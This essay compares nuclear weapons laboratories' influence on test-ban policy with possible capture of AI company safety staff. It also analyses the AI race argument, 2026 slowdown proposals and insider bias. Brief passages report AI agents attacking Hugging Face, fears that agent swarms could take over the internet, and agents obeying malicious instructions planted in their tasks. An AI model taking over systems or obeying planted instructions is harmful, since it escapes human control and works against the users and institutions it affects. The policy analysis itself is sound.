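The physicist Albert Latter then proposed that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb inside a huge underground cavity, which would muffle the seismic signal. This technique is known as decoupling. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, British and American experts doubted that anyone could prove or disprove its practicality within a year, and thought the question might still be open after several years.

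The doubts about detection helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who supported a full ban, blamed the weapons laboratories for this. In *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear weapons test ban*, DeWitt (1983) recalled a study suggesting that a 300-kiloton bomb could be made to look like a one-kiloton bomb.

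Decoupling worked, but less well than predicted. In 1966 the United States exploded a 0.38-kiloton device in a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, and the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, not 300. The cavity also has to grow in proportion to the explosion, so hiding a big test requires an enormous hole. In 1982 the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden estimated that, with 15 monitoring stations on its territory, the Soviet Union could hide at most two or three kilotons. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel put the limit at one or two kilotons.

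Ordinary detection also improved faster than the negotiators had expected. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as governments had wanted in 1963. Opponents of the ban were right that some cheating was possible, but they greatly overestimated how big a hidden test could be.

### Two directors visit President Carter

Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* describes how, by 1978, the main objection to a ban had shifted from possible Soviet cheating to the reliability of America's own warheads. The laboratories had even less outside competition on that subject.

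On 2 May, officials met at the White House to discuss a test ban that would last for a fixed period. General David Jones, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed any ban at that time, partly because the laboratory directors believed they couldn't maintain enough confidence in the stockpile without tests. But he acknowledged that the directors had been asked about a permanent ban, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee Meeting*. The Joint Chiefs were relying partly on advice about a different ban from the one under discussion.

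Later that month, President Carter decided to seek a five-year ban. That summer his energy secretary, James Schlesinger, brought the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, to meet Carter for almost two hours. Agnew later told Mulkin, in *The View from San Diego*, that they had influenced Carter "with facts" and turned him against the treaty. He cited all the enemies they had made as proof.

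DeWitt also thought that progress stopped after this meeting. But negotiations continued until 1980, and Kincade blamed several other problems, including lobbying by opponents and doubts that the Senate would approve a treaty. The directors probably made Carter more hesitant, but nobody can show that they stopped the ban.

Agnew believed that laboratory scientists had credibility because everyone knew they had "nothing personal to gain". They owned no shares in the weapons programme, but by 1983 Livermore employed more than 7,000 people and had a proposed annual budget of $584 million, and DeWitt thought a strict ban would put the laboratories out of business. A director could sincerely want to protect his colleagues' work without expecting to get richer.

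By the time of the interview, Agnew ran a company that made gas-cooled nuclear reactors, and he complained that people now trusted him less. He was enthusiastic about the reactors, and when Mulkin asked whether he had felt so strongly about them at Los Alamos, he replied that he hadn't known anything about them then. His new job had taught him about the reactors and given him a reason to like them.

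Carter soon heard the opposite advice from people with similar expertise. In August 1978 he received a letter from Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years; Carson Mark, who had led its theoretical division; and Richard Garwin, a long-standing consultant there. They argued that inspections and careful repairs could keep the stockpile reliable, and that resolving the problems inspectors found almost never required a nuclear test. The next month, Batzel repeated that continued testing was essential.

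An article opposing the ban, published alongside DeWitt's, made a good argument for testing. The scientists who judged whether old warheads would work also designed new ones, and tests of the new designs regularly showed them where their calculations were wrong. Without those corrections, the scientists might become overconfident, and others would have less reason to trust their judgment.

Nobody tested warheads often enough to measure their reliability directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of one type would work, scientists would need 59 successful tests in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. In the 1980s the United States carried out fewer than 20 tests a year for all purposes. Confidence in the stockpile had always rested mostly on inspections, calculations and expert judgment.

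### What the tests did for the testers

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied how Livermore's scientists became comfortable with their work. His 1996 book *Nuclear Rites* relies on interviews because secrecy kept him from observing them on the job. He found more variety than he expected. According to MIT News, three-quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians, and a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War.

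Life at the laboratory revolved around designing and testing new weapons. In *Designed for death*, Gusterson told Caldicott that the designers lived for making older designs smaller, lighter and more powerful. Taking part in a test was a rite of passage for young scientists and a particularly intense form of socialization. They had to help solve hard technical problems, then learned in an instant whether the work had succeeded. Success raised their standing and strengthened their ties to their colleagues.

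Testing also affected how scientists thought about nuclear weapons in general. According to MIT Technology Review's review of the book, overcoming the technical obstacles reinforced their belief that people could control these weapons if they handled them competently. They carried this sense of mastery over to deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Gusterson called the tests a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence.

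A successful test is good evidence that a warhead works, but almost no evidence of what a frightened leader would do in a crisis. An AI safety researcher could make a similar mistake if many successful evaluations made her confident that her company could control its models after release. However, Gusterson didn't measure the scientists' opinions before they joined Livermore, and people who already trusted deterrence may have been more willing to work there.

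Herbert York came to oppose testing even though he had been at the centre of this culture. He became Livermore's first director in 1952, then held senior research posts at the Pentagon. In his 1970 book *Race to Oblivion*, he argued that technical solutions alone would keep making the country less secure. Carter appointed him chief negotiator for the test ban, a post he held from 1979 to 1981.

According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), York's support for a complete end to testing grew as he gained distance from his early weapons work. That fits the theory that a group's influence fades after people leave it. But York had also moved from running one laboratory to overseeing military research as a whole, so he had new evidence about what all the weapons were achieving.

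Other former directors took different positions. Harold Brown, who had succeeded Teller at Livermore, was Carter's defence secretary in 1978. Carter told the British prime minister that Brown was willing to give up explosive tests for the length of the treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Agnew still called himself a hawk after leaving Los Alamos. Leaving a weapons laboratory made it easier to support a ban, but not everyone who left did so.

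### Ray Kidder's report

While still working at Livermore, the physicist Ray Kidder sought an independent review of whether the stockpile really needed tests. In February 1982 he asked the scientific advisory committee of the University of California, which managed both Livermore and Los Alamos, to examine the question. According to DeWitt, the answer, after months of prodding, was that the committee would not be allowed to study it.

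In 1987 five congressmen and Senator Edward Kennedy asked Batzel to let Kidder study it for them. Kidder wrote a classified report, and Livermore published an abridged version that October as *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons during a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban*. He concluded that the existing warheads deserved a high degree of confidence and were robust enough for the laboratories to remanufacture them without nuclear tests.

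Managers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published their own reply in the same month. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* argued that tests were still necessary. About a third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems.

Kidder examined the problems with the 14 designs that supporters of testing cited most often and concluded that they had little or no relevance to the 1987 stockpile. In an earlier paper, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, he had argued that three troublesome warheads, the W45, W47 and W52, had entered service without adequate testing. If he was right, their problems showed the danger of deploying poorly tested weapons and did not justify further tests of well-understood ones.

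Kidder also disagreed with his fellow dissenter DeWitt, who thought the laboratories had produced warheads so delicate that they might be hard to reproduce. DeWitt believed the designers had never seriously expected a ban, so they had built weapons that made one difficult. If he was right, this institutional bias would have been especially hard to correct, because the laboratories' past choices would have made their arguments for testing true. Kidder's more detailed study suggested that the designs were sturdier than DeWitt feared.

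Kidder's report changed what politicians could learn from the argument, but didn't settle it. In 1978, Carter had heard eminent people contradict each other about evidence that few others could examine. By 1987, two sides with access to the same classified records had explained how they interpreted the same 14 designs. Members of Congress could ask each side about the other's reasoning instead of just comparing credentials.

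### Paying for confidence without tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Congress then ordered a pause in testing, and the government set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the warheads without nuclear explosions. It combined inspections of old weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. A speaker quoted by USIA (1999), the US government's information agency, put the program's cost from 1992 to October 1999 at $28 billion, which is about $4 billion a year.

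Stewardship gave the laboratories funded work that did not depend on testing, so their directors no longer had a financial reason to oppose a ban. It also gave the directors better evidence about how warheads age. If a director became more comfortable with a ban during the 1990s, either the funding or the evidence could explain the change.

Kidder and Garwin had favoured a simpler approach, with the laboratories replacing old warheads with identical copies of tested designs. Under stewardship, the weapons changed gradually as scientists refurbished them, and the scientists' judgment was supposed to guarantee that they still worked, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against Livermore's weapons work, published a report on the alternatives by a former White House official who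 had overseen the programme's budget. The government had chosen stewardship, which needed a lot of expensive science. That suited the laboratories, though stewardship may also have been the safer choice.

Better evidence came from JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government and hold security clearances. In 1995, a JASON panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell found that the country could have high confidence in the warheads it planned to keep. It also found little benefit in allowing very small tests for a few years before a complete ban. A week after the panel summarised its findings, President Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size.

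JASON wasn't perfectly neutral, since the government paid for its work and the panel included Garwin, who had supported a ban since at least 1978. But the panel also included experienced weapons designers from the laboratories, which made its agreement much more informative than another letter from either side.

On 7 October 1999, the three laboratory directors testified to the Senate about the treaty Clinton had signed. According to USIA, they were cautiously optimistic about stewardship but worried about losing experienced scientists to retirement. Browne (1999), in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship*, told senators they could not take the stockpile's safety and reliability for granted. This was milder than what Agnew and Batzel had told Carter, but it still gave senators a reason to keep funding the laboratories.

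Six days later, the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against. It needed 67 to pass. Only four Republicans voted for it, so party politics probably mattered more than the directors' testimony. Senator John Warner, the Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said there was "no technical urgency" to resume testing, according to International Information Programs, a State Department service. So even some opponents of the treaty were willing to go without tests for the time being.

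Batzel's 1978 claim that the deterrent would not stay credible for long without tests now looks wrong. The directors have had to assess the stockpile every year since the mid-1990s, and the government has never announced that any of them found a technical need for a nuclear test. When President Trump called for new testing in October 2025, he cited other countries' programmes, not doubts about American warheads.

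Some of the laboratories' worries were justified, though. In 1980 Joseph Landauer, a Livermore manager, warned that exact replacement materials might become unavailable. During the 2000s, the government found that it had lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a classified material for the W76 warhead. Relearning the process delayed the warhead's refurbishment by at least a year, but didn't require a nuclear test.

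The laboratories' own research also helped disprove some of the gloomier predictions. Officials had expected the plutonium cores of warheads to last perhaps 45 to 60 years. In 2006 JASON reviewed work by Los Alamos and Livermore and agreed that most types of core should last at least a century. In 2009 it found that the laboratories could extend the warheads' lives for decades with methods they already used. George Miller, who had co-written Livermore's reply to Kidder and later became the laboratory's director, objected that the 2009 summary understated the difficulties.

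This record is strong evidence but not proof, because nobody has exploded one of the refurbished warheads. The annual assessments also come from laboratories that the government pays to keep the weapons working without tests. JASON's reviews matter for that reason. In 2019, JASON warned that research on ageing plutonium had not received enough priority.

DeWitt's forecast about the laboratories was wrong too, although the critics had been more accurate about the warheads. He expected that a treaty banning explosions above one kiloton would effectively put the laboratories out of business, but testing stopped altogether and they stayed large and well funded.

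### How AI companies differ

The government owned the weapons laboratories, but contractors ran them. A Lockheed Martin subsidiary, for example, managed Sandia (Robinson, 1999, *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*). The laboratories' scientists had salaries and careers to protect, but no shares that would become worth millions if testing continued. The directors still tended to favour what helped their institutions, much as the auditors in Bazerman's experiments favoured their clients.

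The direction of the bias was also different. A laboratory director had an interest in doubting his warheads, because doubt justified more tests and research. A company that wants to launch an AI model usually has an interest in vouching for it. AI safety staff may sometimes benefit from raising doubts, as the directors did, for example when they ask for a larger research budget. Sounding cautious is therefore not a reliable sign that an expert is independent.

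A weapons scientist who revealed classified data could go to prison, a much harsher threat than the lost shares or lawsuit an AI company employee might face. But the government owned the secrets, so it could show them to JASON without the laboratories' permission. Officials could then read the full classified reports even when the public saw only a summary. In the United States, most outside evaluators of AI models need the company's permission to see its confidential information, and Anthropic could remove most of the best evidence from METR's public report.

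Congress could copy what it did with Kidder more easily than it could create an AI version of JASON. It could ask an AI company to let an employee who disagrees with a safety decision review the internal evidence, then publish her report alongside the company's reply. A company would be freer to refuse than Livermore was, unless the law required it to agree. The law would also need to protect the employee's job, and members of Congress would have to choose her, because the company would be tempted to pick its mildest critic.

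## Why safety-minded people adopt the race argument

Many physicists joined the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because they feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left the project late in 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building one. Almost all his colleagues stayed. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled that many wanted to see whether the physics worked, some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others worried about their careers.

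Many people who fear AI defend building it with the race argument, which is that a responsible developer or country must stay ahead because a less responsible one would otherwise lead. Someone can believe this on good evidence, but a captured insider would also like to believe it, because it implies that safety researchers make the world safer by helping their employer win.

### The premises and how they could fail

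Anthropic has put the argument briefly in a statement quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", the company believes, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The argument has three premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI whether or not this developer does.
2. The outcome depends on who leads.
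3. This developer is more careful than whoever would lead in its place.

All three premises are empirical. The first could fail if only a few companies can reach the frontier and each is spending heavily because the others are. A careful company may also make the race more respectable. Liron Shapira, in the debate that Albergotti reported, said that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The second fails if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, because it would then hardly matter who builds it. The third fails if developers are about equally careful, or if competition forces the careful one to behave like the rest.

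Even if all three are true, racing might add more danger than it removes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful lab leads and 20 per cent if its rival does. If the lab holds back, it has a 30 per cent chance of leading, and the overall risk is 17 per cent. If it races, its chance of leading rises to 60 per cent, and the overall risk falls to 14 per cent. But if the faster race leaves everyone less time for testing and adds 4 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the total is 18 per cent, so holding back would have been safer.

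Racing reduces risk only if its benefit, which is the increase in the lab's chance of leading multiplied by the difference in risk between the two leaders, is larger than the risk that racing adds. In this example, the chance of leading rises by 0.3 and the difference in risk is 10 percentage points, so the benefit is 3 points. If the true risk with the rival in front is 14 per cent, the difference is only 4 points and the benefit falls to 1.2 points. The result depends heavily on how careful rivals are, and a lab's staff have little good evidence about that.

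People also apply the race argument to two different contests, one between American companies and the other between the United States and China. Evidence that OpenAI has become more careful weakens Anthropic's case for beating OpenAI, but it doesn't affect the case for either company beating a Chinese lab.

### The argument spreads, 2024 to 2025

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until April 2024, when the company fired him over an alleged leak. He said the document in question was harmless and that he had annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI said his warnings had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

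In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He thought superintelligence would give whichever country had it a decisive military advantage, and that American labs' security was too weak to keep their secrets from China. He also wanted a lead for safety reasons, because a country a year or two ahead could slow down at the most dangerous moment and stay ahead, while one only a month or two ahead could not. By then he was starting an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if his forecast was right.

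In October 2024 Dario Amodei made a more hopeful version of the case in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep its adversaries from getting the same equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped organise the 2023 call for a six-month pause, disputed the second premise. He replied that the coalition would probably lose control of its AI before it could use it to defeat anyone.

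After the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive reasoning model in January 2025, Amodei published an essay defending limits on chip exports to China. He estimated that an earlier DeepSeek model had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was in line with the industry's usual progress. He thought export controls could decide whether China had millions of advanced chips by 2026 or 2027. If China didn't get them, he argued, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems would help build better ones.

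In January 2025, AI's growing ability to improve itself was a reason to get ahead, but by September 2026 it was the first of the two reasons Amodei gave for slowing down.

Governments also changed how they talked about AI safety. On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also told CAISI to assess foreign AI and resist burdensome foreign rules on American companies.

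The new names are poor evidence of what the institutes' staff believed, because politicians chose them. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, said it had focused on security from the start, and both institutes kept testing models for serious dangers. But the new American mandate gave CAISI a reason to favor one answer to the third premise. In September 2025 it reported that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The finding may well be right, but the minister responsible for CAISI had told it to help American AI win.

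### Reasons to believe it

The best evidence for the first premise is what happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon. In February 2026 the company opposed the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and the Trump administration publicly cut ties with it. Murgia recounts in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours and that Google followed. OpenAI said it had negotiated its safeguards independently. Whether or not those safeguards were adequate, the Pentagon still had suppliers after Anthropic refused.

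Attempts to slow everyone down at once have a poor record too. No major lab paused after the 2023 open letter. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Chinese developers have also kept up fairly well. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That is close to his estimate for DeepSeek almost two years earlier, so by his figures the export controls have not lengthened the lead much, though they may have kept it from shrinking.

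Being ahead can also give a company influence over its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about such practices. He also thinks that a company that races to set an example encourages others to copy the racing as well as the example.

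In September, after the White House accord on AI safety, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place." Amodei makes a much weaker claim in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. This weaker claim would not justify taking large risks to move from second place to first.

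### What Chinese developers say and do

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University warned that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Such talk makes other countries look like enemies, which discourages the cooperation needed for safety and may start a real race. Developers would then be tempted to neglect safety, and the winner might gain too much power. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American companies and officials had presented a Chinese race to superintelligence as fact, though the evidence for it was weak.

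The evidence that China is racing to build AGI is mixed. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that his company's goal is AGI and that its main problem is a shortage of advanced chips, not money. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual aim. But the Chinese government's main AI plan, published in August 2025, is mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services. At least some Chinese companies are therefore trying to build AGI or superintelligence, as American companies are, but the state has not publicly committed to building it first.

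Chinese companies and officials have also taken some steps on safety. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments similar to those Western labs had made in Seoul. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither step proves much, since voluntary promises are easy to make and the proposed organisation would also increase China's influence.

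Chinese readers also have reasons to be suspicious. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. The proposal did ask for cooperation while also supporting keeping chips from China. In his reply to Calvin, reproduced by thezvi, Amodei argues that controls let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a position of strength. The controls might do that, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that safety is the purpose.

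### The capture reading

The race argument is useful to an AI company because almost anything good for the business also counts as good for safety. Buying more computing power, hiring a rival's best engineers and releasing a model on time all help the responsible developer stay ahead. The argument also appeals to officials who want American technology to win. An employee with friends at the company and shares in it has several reasons to find the argument persuasive before she has examined its premises.

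Distrust of competitors can make a rival's good behaviour hard to recognise. If OpenAI publishes a safety plan, an Anthropic employee who already distrusts OpenAI may call it public relations, and an OpenAI employee may dismiss an Anthropic plan the same way. Zarkesh worries about an institutional incentive to distrust competitors, and Coxon describes colleagues who thought that nobody else would act responsibly.

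In its S-1, the filing for its share sale, Anthropic gave investors a more commercial version of the race argument. It justified keeping pace mainly by the survival of its business, which it said would lose to rivals unless AI helped it build better AI. thezvi reads the filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. Such a filing has to warn investors about what could go wrong, so the lawyers had good reason to stress competition. Still, thezvi says the filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

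Some of what Anthropic has done in the name of the race doesn't fit this reading well. Amodei says that supporting export controls has caused trouble with industry partners the company depends on heavily. Its dispute with the Pentagon damaged its relations with the government it wanted to help win the race. A company that used the race argument only to justify whatever was profitable would probably have avoided both. But the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so supporting them isn't purely a sacrifice.

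### What happened when rivals offered to slow down

If a developer keeps building AI because it fears careless rivals, it should become more willing to slow down when those rivals slow down. Events in late 2026 partly tested this prediction.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had since changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

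Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who also backed the call, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back what they developed. Murgia noted that Amodei and Altman still intended to train new generations of models.

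OpenAI then made two sacrifices. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and in November it published a measure of its progress that it had previously kept secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in material it hasn't seen. The company reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

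| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

(The probabilities assume natural logarithms and are geometric averages.)

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain perplexity score until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not name a first limit or a date. The scores also depend on the test material, which for OpenAI is its own private code, and they miss improvements made after the initial stage of training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2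 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress made in those years.

The disclosure was still useful and gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei called the measure a step towards a common yardstick. Zarkesh complained that Amodei's essay had dismissed an important OpenAI safety disclosure in one sentence, according to IT之家. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes, though, that a post by OpenAI's Pachocki linked to Amodei's September essay in support of shared safeguards.

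On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay and other slowdown steps. Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. They wanted the labs to agree on those standards, while Amodei wanted Congress to write them into law. Neither company made its steps conditional on the other's.

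Anthropic's delay was real but limited. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time, and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. Investors didn't obviously punish the company, whose shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but one day's price is weak evidence, and they might have reacted much worse to a longer delay.

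The race argument weakened between the American companies. Amodei no longer treated his rivals' carelessness as a reason to stay in front, and instead treated competition as a problem for all of them to solve. It's less clear that OpenAI's offers caused this, because Amodei gave other reasons for the delay and had called for a slowdown before Altman publicly offered to match it.

The argument about China changed little. In November Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted any slowdown to come with chip restrictions and better protection against theft, so that China could not overtake. OpenAI likewise wrote that developers must keep competing "commercially and nationally".

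In September Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it bought "even an extra year or two", but a lead of six to 12 months is too short for that. Six weeks uses up between 12 and 23 per cent of it, and a full year would use up all of it. American companies could slow for longer only if export controls lengthened their lead or China agreed to slow as well. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a line for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but that agreement doesn't cover the pace of development. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if China has to push the frontier forward by itself. If he is right, the companies could slow down more than they are doing now.

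Amodei's view rests only partly on China. He also expects enormous benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Safety staff who rely on the race argument could answer the same question. Anyone who would still refuse to pause has other reasons for building AI, as most of the physicists at Los Alamos had other reasons to continue once Germany was out of the race.

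## How to tell capture from a justified change of mind

An employee who comes to accept the race argument after a year at a lab may have learned how careless its rivals are, or she may have absorbed the view from her colleagues. Outsiders usually can't tell which. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded the same problem with bank regulators, whose decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning several causes could each explain them. No single test solves this problem, but some kinds of evidence are much more informative than others.

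### What a suspect cause shows

"You only believe that because you work there" is a claim about what caused a belief, and the cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both explains his belief and supports it. Likewise, a researcher might think a model is safe because her job at the lab let her see the test results. The accusation matters only if her job influenced her belief in some way unrelated to whether the model is safe.

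Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) discusses a well-known example of such an influence. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he might have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

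Ronald Dworkin thought that people in Cohen's position needn't worry, because if their reasons are good, they were simply lucky to grow up or study where they did. Vavova replies with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenter then emails to say that the video contained hidden cues for half of the participants, all of whom found the data compelling. You can't reasonably conclude that you were in the other half just because you think pet therapy works. The experimenter, however, can go on trusting her own reading of the data, because although she might also have seen hidden cues at some point, she has no particular reason to think so.

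Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means the reason can't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. A safety researcher with a large block of share options has some reason of this kind, because the experiments on auditors and on students bargaining over a lawsuit suggest that people in her position read ambiguous evidence in their own side's favour. Rereading the test results and finding them convincing again would not address this concern. It would help if a stranger with no stake in the company repeated her analysis and got the same result.

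White objected that a rule about independence can lead to scepticism about almost everything if it makes us give up every belief unless we can independently show that we are reliable. Vavova agrees that such a rule goes too far, so hers applies only when there is evidence of an error. A critic therefore has to give some reason to think that a lab employee's salary has affected her, and can't just challenge her to prove that it hasn't, since nobody could prove that.

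White also argued that discoveries like Cohen's worry us only because they show that equally capable people disagree with us, or would. But if a dictator brainwashed everyone, their agreement would not make their beliefs more reliable. Similarly, a lab's staff can't take much comfort from agreeing with one another.

Outsiders can be too quick to accuse an insider of bias. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) describes a tempting argument for doing so. Applied to a lab employee who says a risk is manageable, the argument would be that the risk is not manageable and she is clever and well informed, so she must be biased. Anyone could use that argument to dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, including people who know far more than they do.

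A better argument starts from something known to distort judgment. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a man who insists that Aksel played best at a school music contest is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performance. You would have less reason to do so if he were a professional judge who had trained himself not to favour his own students. Someone who wants to discount a lab researcher's opinion should therefore name the pressure on her and check whether anything offsets it, such as a second team that repeats her tests.

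### How much a reassuring statement is worth

Captured insiders make reassurance less informative, but they don't make it worthless. Suppose that uncaptured insiders say "the risk is manageable" with probability 0.8 if it is manageable and 0.3 if it isn't, because the evidence is unclear and they sometimes misread it. Captured insiders, who make up a share *c* of the total, always say it. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the statement is if the risk is manageable than if it isn't:

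(0.8(1 − *c*) + *c*) / (0.3(1 − *c*) + *c*)

An outsider multiplies her odds by this ratio when she hears the statement. If she first thinks the risk is equally likely to be manageable or not, she should end up with the probabilities in this table.

| Share captured | Ratio for a reassuring statement | Chance the risk is manageable after reassurance | Ratio for an alarmed statement | Chance the risk is manageable after alarm |
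|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 73% | 0.29 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 1.91 | 66% | 0.29 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 58% | 0.29 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 53% | 0.29 | 22% |

Capture makes alarmed statements rarer but no less informative, because only uncaptured insiders make them. They do so with probability 0.2 if the risk is manageable and 0.7 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.7 however many of their colleagues are captured.

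Real capture is probably less complete than this. Suppose a captured insider is only more inclined to reassure, and does so with probability 0.9 if the risk is manageable and 0.6 if it isn't. She then raises an alarm with probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, a ratio of 0.25, which makes her warning slightly stronger evidence than one from an uncaptured colleague.

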